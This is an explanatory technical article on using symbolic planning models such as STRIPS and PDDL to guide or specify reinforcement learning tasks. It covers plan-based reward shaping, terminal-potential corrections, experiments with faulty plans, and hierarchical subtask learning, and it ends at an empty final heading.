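# Symbolic planning models as guidance or task specification for reinforcement learning, and what happens when the model is incomplete

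## What a symbolic planning model is and how a learning agent can use one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most numerical reward. An automated planner also chooses actions, but it works out a sequence that leads to the goal before acting. It does this from a written description of the task, called a symbolic planning model or domain model. The model lists facts about the world, the available actions with the conditions and results of each, the starting situation, and the goal.

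Symbolic planning can be combined with reinforcement learning. A person writes down the part of the task they understand, for instance that a locked door needs a key, and the agent learns the rest by practice, such as how to steer between the walls. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ryan with introducing the idea in 2002. They say that plans reduce the practice the agent needs, and that a user can set a new task by writing a new goal instead of programming a new reward.

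A symbolic model written by a person is limited by what that person knows and remembers. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that has to fetch a key, recharge, open a door and reach a spot in the room behind it. A user who writes a model for this robot may not know that its battery is small, or may forget that only one of several keys fits. How much harm these gaps do depends on how the agent learns and what the model is for.

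### Learning from reward

The usual mathematical description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- S, the set of states. A state of the household records everything that matters to what happens next: the robot's position, its battery level, the key it holds, the position of the door.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent, such as a move to a neighbouring cell.
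- p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- r(s, a, s′), the reward for that step.
- γ, the discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value, so with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 today.

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from following the policy from there, and an optimal policy makes this value as large as possible. The agent does not know p or r in advance. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, grade problems by how much access the agent has to its MDP. In the common reinforcement learning setting, the agent can only act, observe the result and start again when the episode ends, whereas a planner has the rules in a compact written form.

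Q-learning is a simple method for learning a policy from experience. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which stands for the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to keep exploring. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores the values in a table.

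That guarantee applies only in the long run, which can be very long. In the household task the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero in every state except the goal. Suppose that every estimate starts at zero. Until the robot reaches the goal, r is 0 and the best estimate in the next state is 0, so the correction is 0 and the table stays the same no matter how many moves the robot makes. The first success changes only the entry for the last move before the goal. On a later pass, the entry for the move before that one gains some value, and in this way value gradually spreads back from the goal.

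The wait for the first success grows very fast with the length of the task. If only one sequence of twenty moves led to the goal, with four options at each move, an agent choosing at random would find it about once in a trillion attempts. Real tasks are easier than this because a robot can wander off and come back, but *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that random exploration with a small ε is still unlikely to find a long and specific path to reward in a reasonable time. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) adds the problem of credit assignment, which is to work out which of the many actions in a successful attempt mattered. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes systematic exploration under sparse reward as still "poorly understood".

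Language-model agents run into the same difficulty. In one common training method, the agent makes a group of attempts at a task and the algorithm compares them with one another. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) points out that if every attempt fails, the task contributes nothing to that training step. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred independent attempts, a group of eight will include a success about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 nearly half the time. The paper therefore proposes making more attempts, and argues that this removes the reason to add intermediate rewards. That argument is fair when the agent already succeeds occasionally. But if the agent starts with almost no chance of success, no practical number of attempts would include one, and such an agent has the most to gain from written knowledge of the task.

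### Facts, actions and plans

The classic form for that knowledge is STRIPS, named after a problem-solving program from the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, designed it for robots that move between rooms and push boxes. In modern notation, a STRIPS model has four parts, ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of fluents, which are facts that can be true or false, such as `door-open`. A is the set of symbolic actions, not the low-level actions of the MDP. I is the initial state, and G is the goal, a set of fluents that must all be true at the end. A symbolic state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, so n fluents allow 2ⁿ symbolic states.

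Each symbolic action has preconditions, add effects and delete effects. To apply an action a to a symbolic state s, the planner goes through these steps:

1. Check that every precondition of a is in s. If one is missing, the action is unavailable.
2. Remove the delete effects of a from s.
3. Add the add effects of a.

Applying action a in state s gives the new state s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s. For example, the office robot of Illanes and colleagues has an action `deliver-coffee` with the precondition `have-coffee`, the add effects `delivered-coffee` and `at-office`, and the delete effect `have-coffee`. If the robot carries both coffee and mail, the action changes the state from {`have-coffee`, `have-mail`} to {`have-mail`, `delivered-coffee`, `at-office`}. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be applied in order from I and ends in a state that contains every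 fluent in G.

The description of `deliver-coffee` does not mention the mail, so the model leaves the mail where it was. An earlier system by Green needed a separate logical statement for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as boxes staying put while the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes dropped these statements. In their system, an action's description lists only what changes, and the planner assumes that everything else stays the same. Planning models also follow what Chen and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, under which any fact absent from the state is false. Both conventions keep models short, but they also mean that a planner cannot distinguish an effect the writer forgot from one that does not exist.

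The standard language for such models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a PDDL description consists of a domain file, which defines the predicates, object types and actions, and a problem file, which lists the particular objects, the initial facts and the goal. One domain file can therefore serve many tasks. STRIPS, the basic subset of PDDL, can only express facts as true or false. The later PDDL 2.1 adds numbers and time, so a writer who knows that a robot's battery level matters can include it in the model.

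### The household robot

Guan and colleagues use a robot in a small grid of cells with several keys, a charging dock and a locked red door that has a green cell behind it. The robot must pick up the red key, charge itself at the dock, open the door and go to the green cell.

In the fuller of two models that the authors wrote for this task, the imagined user knows about the charging dock but believes that any key will open the door. The initial state is {`at-starting-room`} and the goal is {`at-destination`}. There are five actions, of which these are two:

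| | `open_door` | `pass_through_door` |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | `has-key` | `door-open`, `charged` |
| Add effects | `door-open` | `at-final-room`, `door-ajar` |
| Delete effects | none | none |

A plan is easiest to find by working backwards from the goal. Only `go_to_destination` makes `at-destination` true, and it needs `at-final-room`. Only `pass_through_door` supplies that, and it needs both `door-open` and `charged`. Each of those comes from an action of its own, and both of these actions need `has-key`, which comes from picking up a key. Every plan therefore has at least five steps. Run forwards from the initial state, one such plan goes as follows:

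| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | Fluents that become true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pickup_key(red)` | none | `has-key`, `holding(red)` |
| 2 | `charge_door` (the recharging step) | `has-key` | `charged` |
| 3 | `open_door` | `has-key` | `door-open` |
| 4 | `pass_through_door` | `door-open`, `charged` | `at-final-room`, `door-ajar` |
| 5 | `go_to_destination` | `at-final-room` | `at-destination` |

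The model allows any of three keys in step 1 and either order for steps 2 and 3, so there are six plans of this length. Only the plan in the table works in the actual house. The other two keys do not fit, and a robot that opens the door before recharging has no power left to go through it.

None of the five actions has a delete effect, so at the end of the plan the symbolic state still contains `at-starting-room` alongside `at-destination`. This is wrong as a description of the robot but harmless for planning, since no action requires the robot to have left the first room. The published listing also declares a fluent `charge`, while the actions use `charged`. Software can catch this kind of error. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* reports that validation with a planner reliably exposes inconsistent names and missing objects. But the same check would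 pass a model that wrongly lets every key open the door, because the planner cannot compare the files with the actual environment.

The smaller model describes the task as understood by a user who doesn't know that the door is locked or that the robot needs to recharge. It has only two actions, `pass_through_door`, which has no preconditions, and `go_to_destination`. The plan consists of these two actions in that order.

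### One symbolic state, many detailed states

A learning agent needs a labelling function to connect symbols like `door-open` to the states of the MDP. Illanes and colleagues write this function as L: S → 2^P, where S is the set of MDP states, P is the set of fluents, and L(s) is the set of fluents that are true in state s. A programmer can write the function by hand for a simple simulator. For messier inputs, Guan and colleagues suggest training a binary classifier for each fluent.

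The labelling function maps detailed states to labels but not back, and it discards much of the detail. The smaller household model, for example, has no fluents for keys or charge. If, for illustration, the first room has 30 free cells, the battery has 20 levels and the robot can hold one of three keys or none, there are 30 × 20 × 4 = 2,400 detailed states while the door is shut, and the function returns {`at-starting-room`} for all of them. The lost detail matters more later in the task, when a robot at the open door has the same label whether its battery is charged or dead, but can still reach the goal only if it is charged.

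Symbolic actions are just as loosely connected to what the robot does. Nilsson and Fikes warned readers to distinguish an operator, which transforms a description, from the routine that moves the machine. `pass_through_door` is one line in a model, but the robot needs a series of moves to carry it out. It usually has to learn these moves, and the result may not match the effects listed in the model. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate terms for the same reason, with "symbolic states" for the planner's sets of facts and another term for the learning agent's states.

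### Guidance and task specification

On the project page for their paper, Guan and colleagues give two reasons for combining planning with reinforcement learning. Symbolic knowledge can guide an agent through a long task, and it gives people a natural way to state goals and constraints.

In guidance, the model directs the agent's learning, but the reward for success comes from a separate source, such as a simulator that returns a reward of 1 when the robot enters the green cell, or a person who presses a button. This is called the environment reward. In task specification, the model's own goal, G, defines the reward. After each move, a program applies the labelling function and gives a reward if the result shows that every goal fluent in G is true.

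The difference between guidance and task specification matters when the model is wrong. For example, a user might mistakenly write `at-final-room` as the goal when the robot is supposed to reach the green cell. If the model is used as guidance, a robot that stops just inside the door gets no environment reward, because the simulator gives reward only at the green cell. Learning can therefore, in principle, correct the mistake. If the model specifies the task, the same robot gets the full reward. Its policy is optimal under the only reward it has, and further training will make it better at stopping inside the door, so someone outside the learning process has to notice the mistake.

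Suppose the goal is right but the action descriptions are wrong, so the plan sends the robot to the door with the yellow key. The robot then gets no reward, whether the model is used to guide learning or to specify the task, because the reward depends on the goal and the labelling function, not on the action descriptions. One system can therefore use a model in both ways. Illanes and colleagues use the goal to define the reward and the actions to supply a plan that guides learning. The effect of a fault depends on how the faulty part is used.

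However, an environment reward is not enough by itself to correct a faulty model. When the reward is sparse, a robot receives zero at every step if its plan cannot work, but also if the plan is good and the robot has not practised enough to carry it out. The robot cannot tell from these zeros which line of the model is wrong. If the guidance keeps the robot away from the goal altogether, the robot never receives the reward it needs to correct that guidance.

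### Incomplete and incorrect models

According to Guan and colleagues, most existing frameworks assume that the symbolic model is both correct and complete. Either assumption can fail without the other. An incomplete model leaves out something true of the task. In the household example, the model has no symbol for the battery because the user does not know about it. The model is also incorrect if it contains something false, such as that the door stays ajar after the robot goes through. The user expects this, but the real door closes behind the robot.

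The keys are harder to classify. The user has left out the condition that the key must be the red one, so the model is incomplete. But because a planner treats the listed preconditions as sufficient, the model also wrongly predicts that the yellow key will open the door. Guan and colleagues describe this fault both ways, as a partial specification of what the door requires and as an incorrect statement that any key will do. STRIPS cannot express "there may be further conditions", so an omission inside an action's description tends to become a false prediction.

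The distinction is still useful because the two faults produce different evidence. When the robot is in the far room and the labelling function returns `at-final-room` without `door-ajar`, the observation contradicts a specific effect of a specific action. If the model instead lacks a fluent for the battery, no observation identifies the fault so directly. The robot attempts `pass_through_door` twice from the same symbolic state, according to the labels, and gets through once and stalls once. No fluent in the model can account for the difference.

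## Turning a plan into extra reward

A designer can use a plan for reward shaping by giving the learning agent a small extra reward for each step of progress along the plan. The agent then gets feedback long before its first success. It still learns a single policy over its low-level actions, and it can leave the plan if another route earns more reward.

Poorly chosen extra rewards can stop an agent from learning the task. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes. In one condition, they gave a bonus for every move that brought the agent closer to the goal and no penalty for moves away from it. An agent can collect this bonus indefinitely by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that doing so has a discounted value of about 2.0, while reaching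 the goal yields at most 1. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs with this bonus.

### Paying for a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping in 1999 that removes the profit from such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the environment reward plus

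F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. For the household robot, the potential could be the number of plan steps completed, divided by the five steps in the plan. With γ = 0.99, the extra rewards are then as follows:

| Move | Φ before | Φ after | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wander without a key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the red key | 0 | 0.2 | +0.198 |
| Wander with the key | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.002 |
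| Recharge at the dock | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.196 |
| Drop the key before recharging | 0.2 | 0 | −0.200 |

A robot that picks up the key and drops it on the next move gains 0.198 and then loses 0.2, which discounting reduces to 0.198, so its net extra reward is zero.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

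[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For instance, the first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Everything in the middle cancels, and the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ is where it starts. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials stay within some fixed limit, the other term shrinks towards zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers the long-run return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies does not change. This property is called policy invariance, and it holds however badly the designer chose the potentials.

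The γ in F is easy to overlook, but Grześ lists the simpler formula Φ(s′) − Φ(s) among those that lack the guarantee. Without the γ, the middle terms no longer cancel completely, and each intermediate state adds a small extra reward proportional to its potential. An agent can then collect more reward by staying where the potential is high.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. A designer who knows the environment's transition probabilities can use a wider range of reward changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set that preserves optimal policies. Reward code from a language model usually comes with no such analysis. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim that the rewards it tests preserve optimal policies, because they omit the discount correction and may include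 penalties for standing still. It also notes that even a bonus that an agent can collect only once per milestone can change which route the agent prefers.

In 2003, Wiewiora found that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial estimates for state s and then learning from the environment reward alone (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). The agent in effect starts with the designer's guesses rather than zeros, then corrects them through experience. A bad guess does no permanent damage, but the agent may need a lot of experience to overwrite it.

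### From a plan to a potential

The theorem allows any potential, so the designer still has to find a useful one. In 2008 Grześ and Kudenko, in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, computed it from a STRIPS model. Their test task was a maze of rooms and halls in which an agent collects flags and carries them to a goal. The method has six steps:

1. Write the model. Theirs had two kinds of action: `MOVE`, between adjoining areas, and `TAKE`, for a flag in the same area as the agent. The initial state listed which areas adjoin and where each flag was.
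2. Run a planner once, before learning starts. For their maze the plan had 16 actions.
3. Apply the plan's actions one after another to the initial symbolic state, and number the resulting states from 0.
4. During learning, apply the labelling function to the agent's current state and look up the result in the numbered list. The number is the potential.
5. If the symbolic state is not on the list, use the number of the last listed state that the agent visited.
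6. Compute F from the potentials before and after the move, and add it to the reward in the learning update.

A symbolic state records the flags as well as the agent's location, so the same hall can appear at several points in the list. Devlin and Kudenko printed such a list for a nine-step plan in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016). Hall A is numbered 0 when the agent starts there, 3 when it comes back with flag A, and 8 when it passes through with flags A and B. They also multiplied the numbers by a scaling factor so that the last step had a potential equal to the largest possible reward. With six flags worth 100 each and nine steps, each step added 600/9, or about 67, to the potential.

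Step 5 is meant for faulty plans. If every unlisted state had a potential of zero, an agent that had reached step 6 of the plan would lose six points for leaving it. Grześ and Kudenko warn that this penalty may trap the agent where it is if the plan's next step is impossible. Under their rule, leaving the plan is neither rewarded nor punished, apart from the small penalty for any move that makes no progress. An agent can reach the same unlisted state from different points in the plan, so the program stores the highest number used for that state so far, which keeps its potential from changing constantly.

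The rule makes the potential depend on where the agent has been as well as where it is. The extra rewards still cancel as long as the potential used at the end of one step is also used at the start of the next. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) gives a formal proof for a similar case by treating the memory of where the agent has been as part of the state. The environment reward doesn't depend on this memory, so the best policy for the original task remains best.

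### The flag-collecting experiments

Grześ and Kudenko used a 13-by-18-cell maze with seven areas and six flags. The agent could move in eight directions. An episode ended when it reached the goal cell, however many flags it had, and the reward was proportional to the number of flags. The agent can easily learn to collect too few flags, because going quickly to the goal with just one earns some reward.

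The experiments tested two learning algorithms, with ten runs of each configuration. SARSA resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best available one. Dyna-Q also learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to practise on simulated moves between real ones. For each algorithm, the experiments compared learning without shaping, the plan-based potential, a potential that counted flags, and the sum of those two potentials. A fifth option took its potentials from a numerical solution of the abstract task, which gives every symbolic state a value, not just those on one plan.

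Without shaping, SARSA did not learn to collect more than one flag in any of the ten runs. It took flag D and went straight to the goal. SARSA learned to collect all six flags only with the plan-based potential or its combination with flag counting, and not in every run. Dyna-Q collected 5.4 flags on average without shaping, and all six in every run with either plan-based option.

The fifth option did surprisingly badly with SARSA, although it contained more information than the plan. Early in training in one run, the agent visited 202 symbolic states, compared with 106 under the plan-based potential. The authors suggest that the agent had too many promising routes to try, so short routes with few flags came to dominate before it had properly learned any long one. If so, the plan helped partly because it concentrated the agent's practice on a single route.

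These results came from a correct and efficient plan. The authors then introduced four faults:

| Fault | What the authors changed | SARSA | Dyna-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan too long | The maze had a door between rooms E and B that the planner did not know about | Found and used the door | Similar |
| Impossible step | The plan used a door between E and B that did not exist | Failed badly | Came close to the best solution |
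| Missing goal condition | The planner did not know about flag B | No better than the faulty plan | Beat the faulty plan, with plan-based shaping |
| Inefficient order | The plan collected the flags in an order that required extra walking | No better than the faulty plan | Beat the faulty plan, but only with flag counting added |

The unknown door was harmless because the agent could skip steps. Room E, once the agent had its flags, was step 6 of the plan and room B was step 9, so going through the door raised the potential by three steps. The imaginary door did much more harm, probably because the real route from E to B led through two areas that were not on the plan at that stage. The potential stayed at 6 in those areas, and each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.06 until it happened to reach room B. Dyna-Q could cope with this because it only had to find the real route once, and its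 simulated practice then spread what it had learned to other states.

The fourth fault shows that even an entirely correct model can give a poor plan. Most STRIPS planners search for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal, regardless of how far the agent has to walk.

These results are thin evidence about faulty models in general, because they come from one maze and, for most of the faults, the authors describe the outcome only in words, without graphs or scores. They also say in the introduction that they will test incorrect definitions of the high-level states, which would amount to errors in the labelling function, but they report no such results. They left for future work the problem of having the agent correct the plan knowledge itself, which Efthymiadis and colleagues later took up.

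Devlin and Kudenko tested a different kind of omission by placing two agents in a similar maze. Each agent had a plan for collecting all six flags on its own, so the plans conflicted. Over 30 repetitions, these pairs still did significantly better than pairs without shaping. Typically one agent gave up its plan and went directly to the goal while the other collected the flags. Pairs with a coordinated plan did better still because they shared the work and finished sooner.

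### Why the potential must be zero when an episode ends

The argument for policy invariance relied on γⁿΦ(sₙ) going to zero as n grows, but most training uses episodes that end after a limited number of steps. The term then keeps a value that depends on where and when the agent stopped.

Grześ shows the consequence with a choice between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. Leaving aside the starting potential, which is the same for both, the shaped reward with γ = 0.99 is about 110 for the first and 990 for the second, so the agent learns to prefer the state that gives no reward.

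A household version shows how this could happen with a plan. Suppose that the designer has set the potential to zero at the goal but nowhere else. One robot follows the first half of the plan, runs out of power after ten moves in a state of potential 0.5, and the simulator ends the episode. Another robot takes 100 moves and reaches the goal, which is worth 1. Again leaving out the starting potential, the returns are:

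- Stranded robot: 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 0.452
- Successful robot: 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.366

The shaped reward gives the robot that failed the higher return. Grześ fixes this by setting Φ(sₙ) = 0 for whatever state an episode ends in. The stranded robot then receives an extra reward of −0.5 on its last move, which cancels the extra reward it earned for its progress. Its return falls to 0, below the successful robot's unchanged 0.366.

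Two apparently simpler remedies fail. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move, but this only shifts the problem back by one state, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state. Giving all final states the same positive potential also fails if γ is below 1, since the agent could collect more of it by ending the episode sooner.

Researchers disagree about what the potential should be when an episode ends only because it reaches a time limit. Grześ, and later Müller and Kudenko, also set it to zero in this case. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep it because a time limit is not a true final state. They calculate that this can bias an episode's return by at most 4% of the largest potential, since their limit is 324 moves and 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04. That is a reasonable defence of their own set-up, but with a limit of 50 moves the bound would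 be about 61%. Keeping the potential makes most sense if the learning algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption and estimates the reward that would have followed.

The 2008 description of plan-based shaping gives no rule for the potential at the end of an episode. If its agents kept their final potential, they earned extra reward for finishing far along the plan. This would have helped them when the plan was good and hurt them when it was faulty, so the results are not a reliable test of the theorem. Devlin and Kudenko set the final potential to zero, and *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning in Long-Sequence Sparse-Reward* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) does the same.

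The correction limits how large the potentials can be. An agent that enters the goal loses its whole potential on that move, so the move earns a negative reward unless the goal reward is at least as large as that potential. Müller and colleagues therefore set Φ(s) = R × step(s) / |P|, where R is the reward at the goal, step(s) is the furthest plan step reached and |P| is the number of steps in the plan. In the household example, a robot that enters the green cell from step 4 loses 0.8 and gains 1, so the move still earns 0.2.

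Long plans cause a further difficulty because the extra reward for going from step k to step k + 1 is proportional to γ(k + 1) − k, which shrinks as k grows. With γ = 0.99, it reaches zero at k = 99 and is negative after that. The problem starts well before then. By the formula of Müller and colleagues, an agent that has just reached step 2 can make 67 further moves without progress before its total extra reward since leaving step 1 turns negative. After reaching step 10, it can make only nine. To avoid this, they propose a potential that grows exponentially with the step number.

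### What the guarantee leaves open

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to produce the potentials, and relies on the set of best policies staying the same even if the potentials are wrong. This holds if final states have zero potential. But the theorem compares policies by their total return and does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy in the time available, as SARSA's failure with the imaginary door suggests.

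Even perfect potentials can fail to help if the agent's initial value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the true optimal value of each state as its potential. When the agent's estimates all started at 1 or at −1, it had still not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. With these potentials, the best action in a state earns exactly 0 and all other actions earn less. If the estimates start at −1, a mediocre action can look better after one trial than an action the agent has never tried, so the agent keeps repeating it. If they start at 1, every action at first turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all.

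Khabibullaev and Dandekar looked at harm during training as well as learning speed. In one of their mazes, a line of lava with a single gap separates the agent from the goal, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only a small area around itself. They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the walking distance around obstacles. The walking-distance potential sped up learning, although the weakest comparison only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over no shaping and caused more than twice as many deaths in lava early in training.

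The end-of-episode rule helps explain these deaths. Both potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the rule also assigns 0 to lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earns about +0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so a fully trained agent has no reason to choose lava. Early in training, an agent has not yet learned this and responds to the immediate reward.

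A potential that counts plan steps is positive, so it instead penalizes the agent when an episode ends. A household robot that makes the goal unreachable at step 3 immediately loses 0.6 if the episode ends there. However, the robot receives the same kind of penalty when it reaches the goal. Müller and Kudenko warn that large penalties on all final states can drive an agent's exploration away from all of them, including the goal.

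In a second maze, with walls instead of lava, some agents with the walking-distance potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was the small bonus that agents get for standing still when the potential is negative. Adding a constant to the potential to remove this bonus did not fix the problem, and the cause remains unclear.

The guarantee also becomes less secure as methods depart from the original formula. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any extra reward into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the optimal policy. Behboudian's group proposed instead to reduce the extra reward gradually to zero by the end of training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic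 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bahrpeyma reviews twelve families of methods, many of which revise their rewards as the agent learns, and considers it an open question how fast such rewards can change before learning becomes unstable.

Finally, the theorem defines the best policy by the environment reward, so the same guarantee that stops a wrong plan from changing the task also stops a correct plan from fixing a wrong reward. Suppose the household simulator mistakenly gives the reward and ends the episode as soon as the robot passes through the door, while the user's plan correctly continues to the green cell. The trained robot will stop inside the door despite the shaping. All final states have a potential of zero, so, as Müller and Kudenko note, any incentive to end in one rather than another must come from the original reward.

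## Turning plan steps into subtasks

Under reward shaping, the agent learns a single policy for the whole task and can ignore the plan. A designer can instead turn each step of the plan, such as fetching coffee, into a subtask with its own learned policy, known as a subtask policy or option. The agent then practises short tasks that each end in a reward, and it can reuse a policy whenever the same step appears in another plan. However, the agent loses some freedom because it chooses among subtasks instead of among all possible sequences of moves.

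### Two levels of learning

Illanes and colleagues define a subtask by its policy, the reward that trains this policy, and the set of states in which the subtask stops. The planner produces a sequence of symbolic actions, each corresponding to a subtask that stops when a chosen effect of the action is true. A higher-level controller picks a subtask, and that subtask's policy picks the moves until the subtask stops. The controller then picks the next one.

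Both levels can use Q-learning. For each subtask o, the agent keeps a separate table Qₒ and updates it after each move with the usual Q-learning rule, replacing r with the subtask's own reward rₒ. This reward could be the ordinary penalty for the move plus a bonus for finishing the subtask. Qₒ is zero in every state where the subtask stops, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the subtask's policy.

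The higher controller has a table Q(s, o) for the value of starting subtask o in state s, and it learns only when a subtask stops. If o took k moves, earned the rewards r₁ to rₖ and stopped in state s′, the correction is:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α · [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Illanes and colleagues print γᵏ⁻¹ in front of every reward in this sum, which appears to be a misprint. With γ = 1 and a reward of −1 per move, an eight-move trip to the coffee machine shifts the estimate towards −8 plus the best estimate for whatever comes next.

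With each move, the algorithm updates every subtask policy, not just the active one. A robot on its way to the mail room therefore also learns something about how to reach the coffee.

### Delivering coffee and mail

The paper's main example is a robot that moves in four directions around a grid of offices. It picks up coffee or mail automatically when it enters the right cell, and hands over whatever it carries when it reaches the office. The penalty is 1 for an ordinary move and 10 for bumping into a wall or stepping on a forbidden cell. The symbolic model has fluents for what the robot carries, what it has delivered and which marked places it has visited, but none for its exact position.

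For the goal {`delivered-coffee`, `delivered-mail`}, a planner might return `get-coffee`, `get-mail`, `deliver-coffee`, `deliver-mail`. The subtask for `deliver-coffee` stops as soon as `at-office` is true. It deliberately makes no reference to coffee so that `deliver-mail`, which requires the same walk, can share the policy.

If the robot starts next to the mail, fetching the coffee first wastes moves. Illanes and colleagues therefore relax the sequence into a partial-order plan, which keeps only the ordering constraints that the task needs:

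- `get-coffee` before `deliver-coffee`
- `get-mail` before `deliver-mail`

Six sequences satisfy both constraints. At the start, the higher controller can choose either `get-coffee` or `get-mail`, and it learns from the rewards of past trips which is better from the robot's current position. It can also learn to avoid sequences that deliver one item before fetching the other, because these need two trips to the office.

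A further problem is that a subtask can change facts that its symbolic action does not mention. The robot may walk over the mail on its way to the coffee, for example. To handle this, the program works backwards through the plan and calculates which facts each remaining part of it needs:

| Steps still to do | Facts that must already be true |
|---|---|
| `deliver-mail` | `delivered-coffee`, `have-mail` |
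| `deliver-coffee`, `deliver-mail` | `have-coffee`, `have-mail` |
| `get-mail`, `deliver-coffee`, `deliver-mail` | `have-coffee` |
| All four | None |

After a subtask stops, the program looks for the shortest remainder of the plan whose required facts are all true. A robot that now holds both coffee and mail can skip `get-mail`, while one that has lost the coffee goes back to the beginning. Illanes and colleagues call this execution monitoring and also have a version for partial-order plans.

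### How much practice the plan saves

Illanes and colleagues tested their method in the office and in a grid world inspired by Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and combines them into tools. Each environment had four tasks of roughly increasing difficulty, with 5 million training steps per task. The baselines were ordinary Q-learning and standard hierarchical learning, which uses the same subtasks but has no plan to restrict which ones the agent can choose. All the hierarchical methods kept their subtask policies from one task to the next.

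On the last office task, the results were as follows:

| Method | Training steps | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order plan | 70,000 | About 10 moves longer than the best route |
| Standard hierarchical learning | 1,800,000 | Comparable, later about 5 moves longer than the best route |
| Q-learning | 3,850,000 | Best route |

The figure of 70,000 steps excludes the practice that the subtask policies had on the three earlier tasks. Standard hierarchical learning needed about 25 times as many steps. It is a fairer comparison than Q-learning because it could also practise on those tasks, while Q-learning had no subtask policies to carry over. But of the three methods, only Q-learning reached the best route, so it would be the best choice given enough time.

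The Minecraft tasks were harder because the model was slightly wrong. An agent that carries wood across a tool bench turns it into a plank, even if it needs the wood for something else. Following a fixed sequence still gave reasonable results after very little training, whereas the partial-order plan did no better than standard hierarchical learning. Execution monitoring improved the partial-order version significantly, but it did not settle on good policies. Being free to choose the order may have given the agent more ways to undo its own work, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

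Adding the plan-based reward shaping of Grześ and Kudenko to both baselines made no noticeable difference in the office and little in the Minecraft world. In these environments, at least, using the plan to restrict the agent's choices helped much more than using it to add reward.

### What a person supplies and what the agent learns

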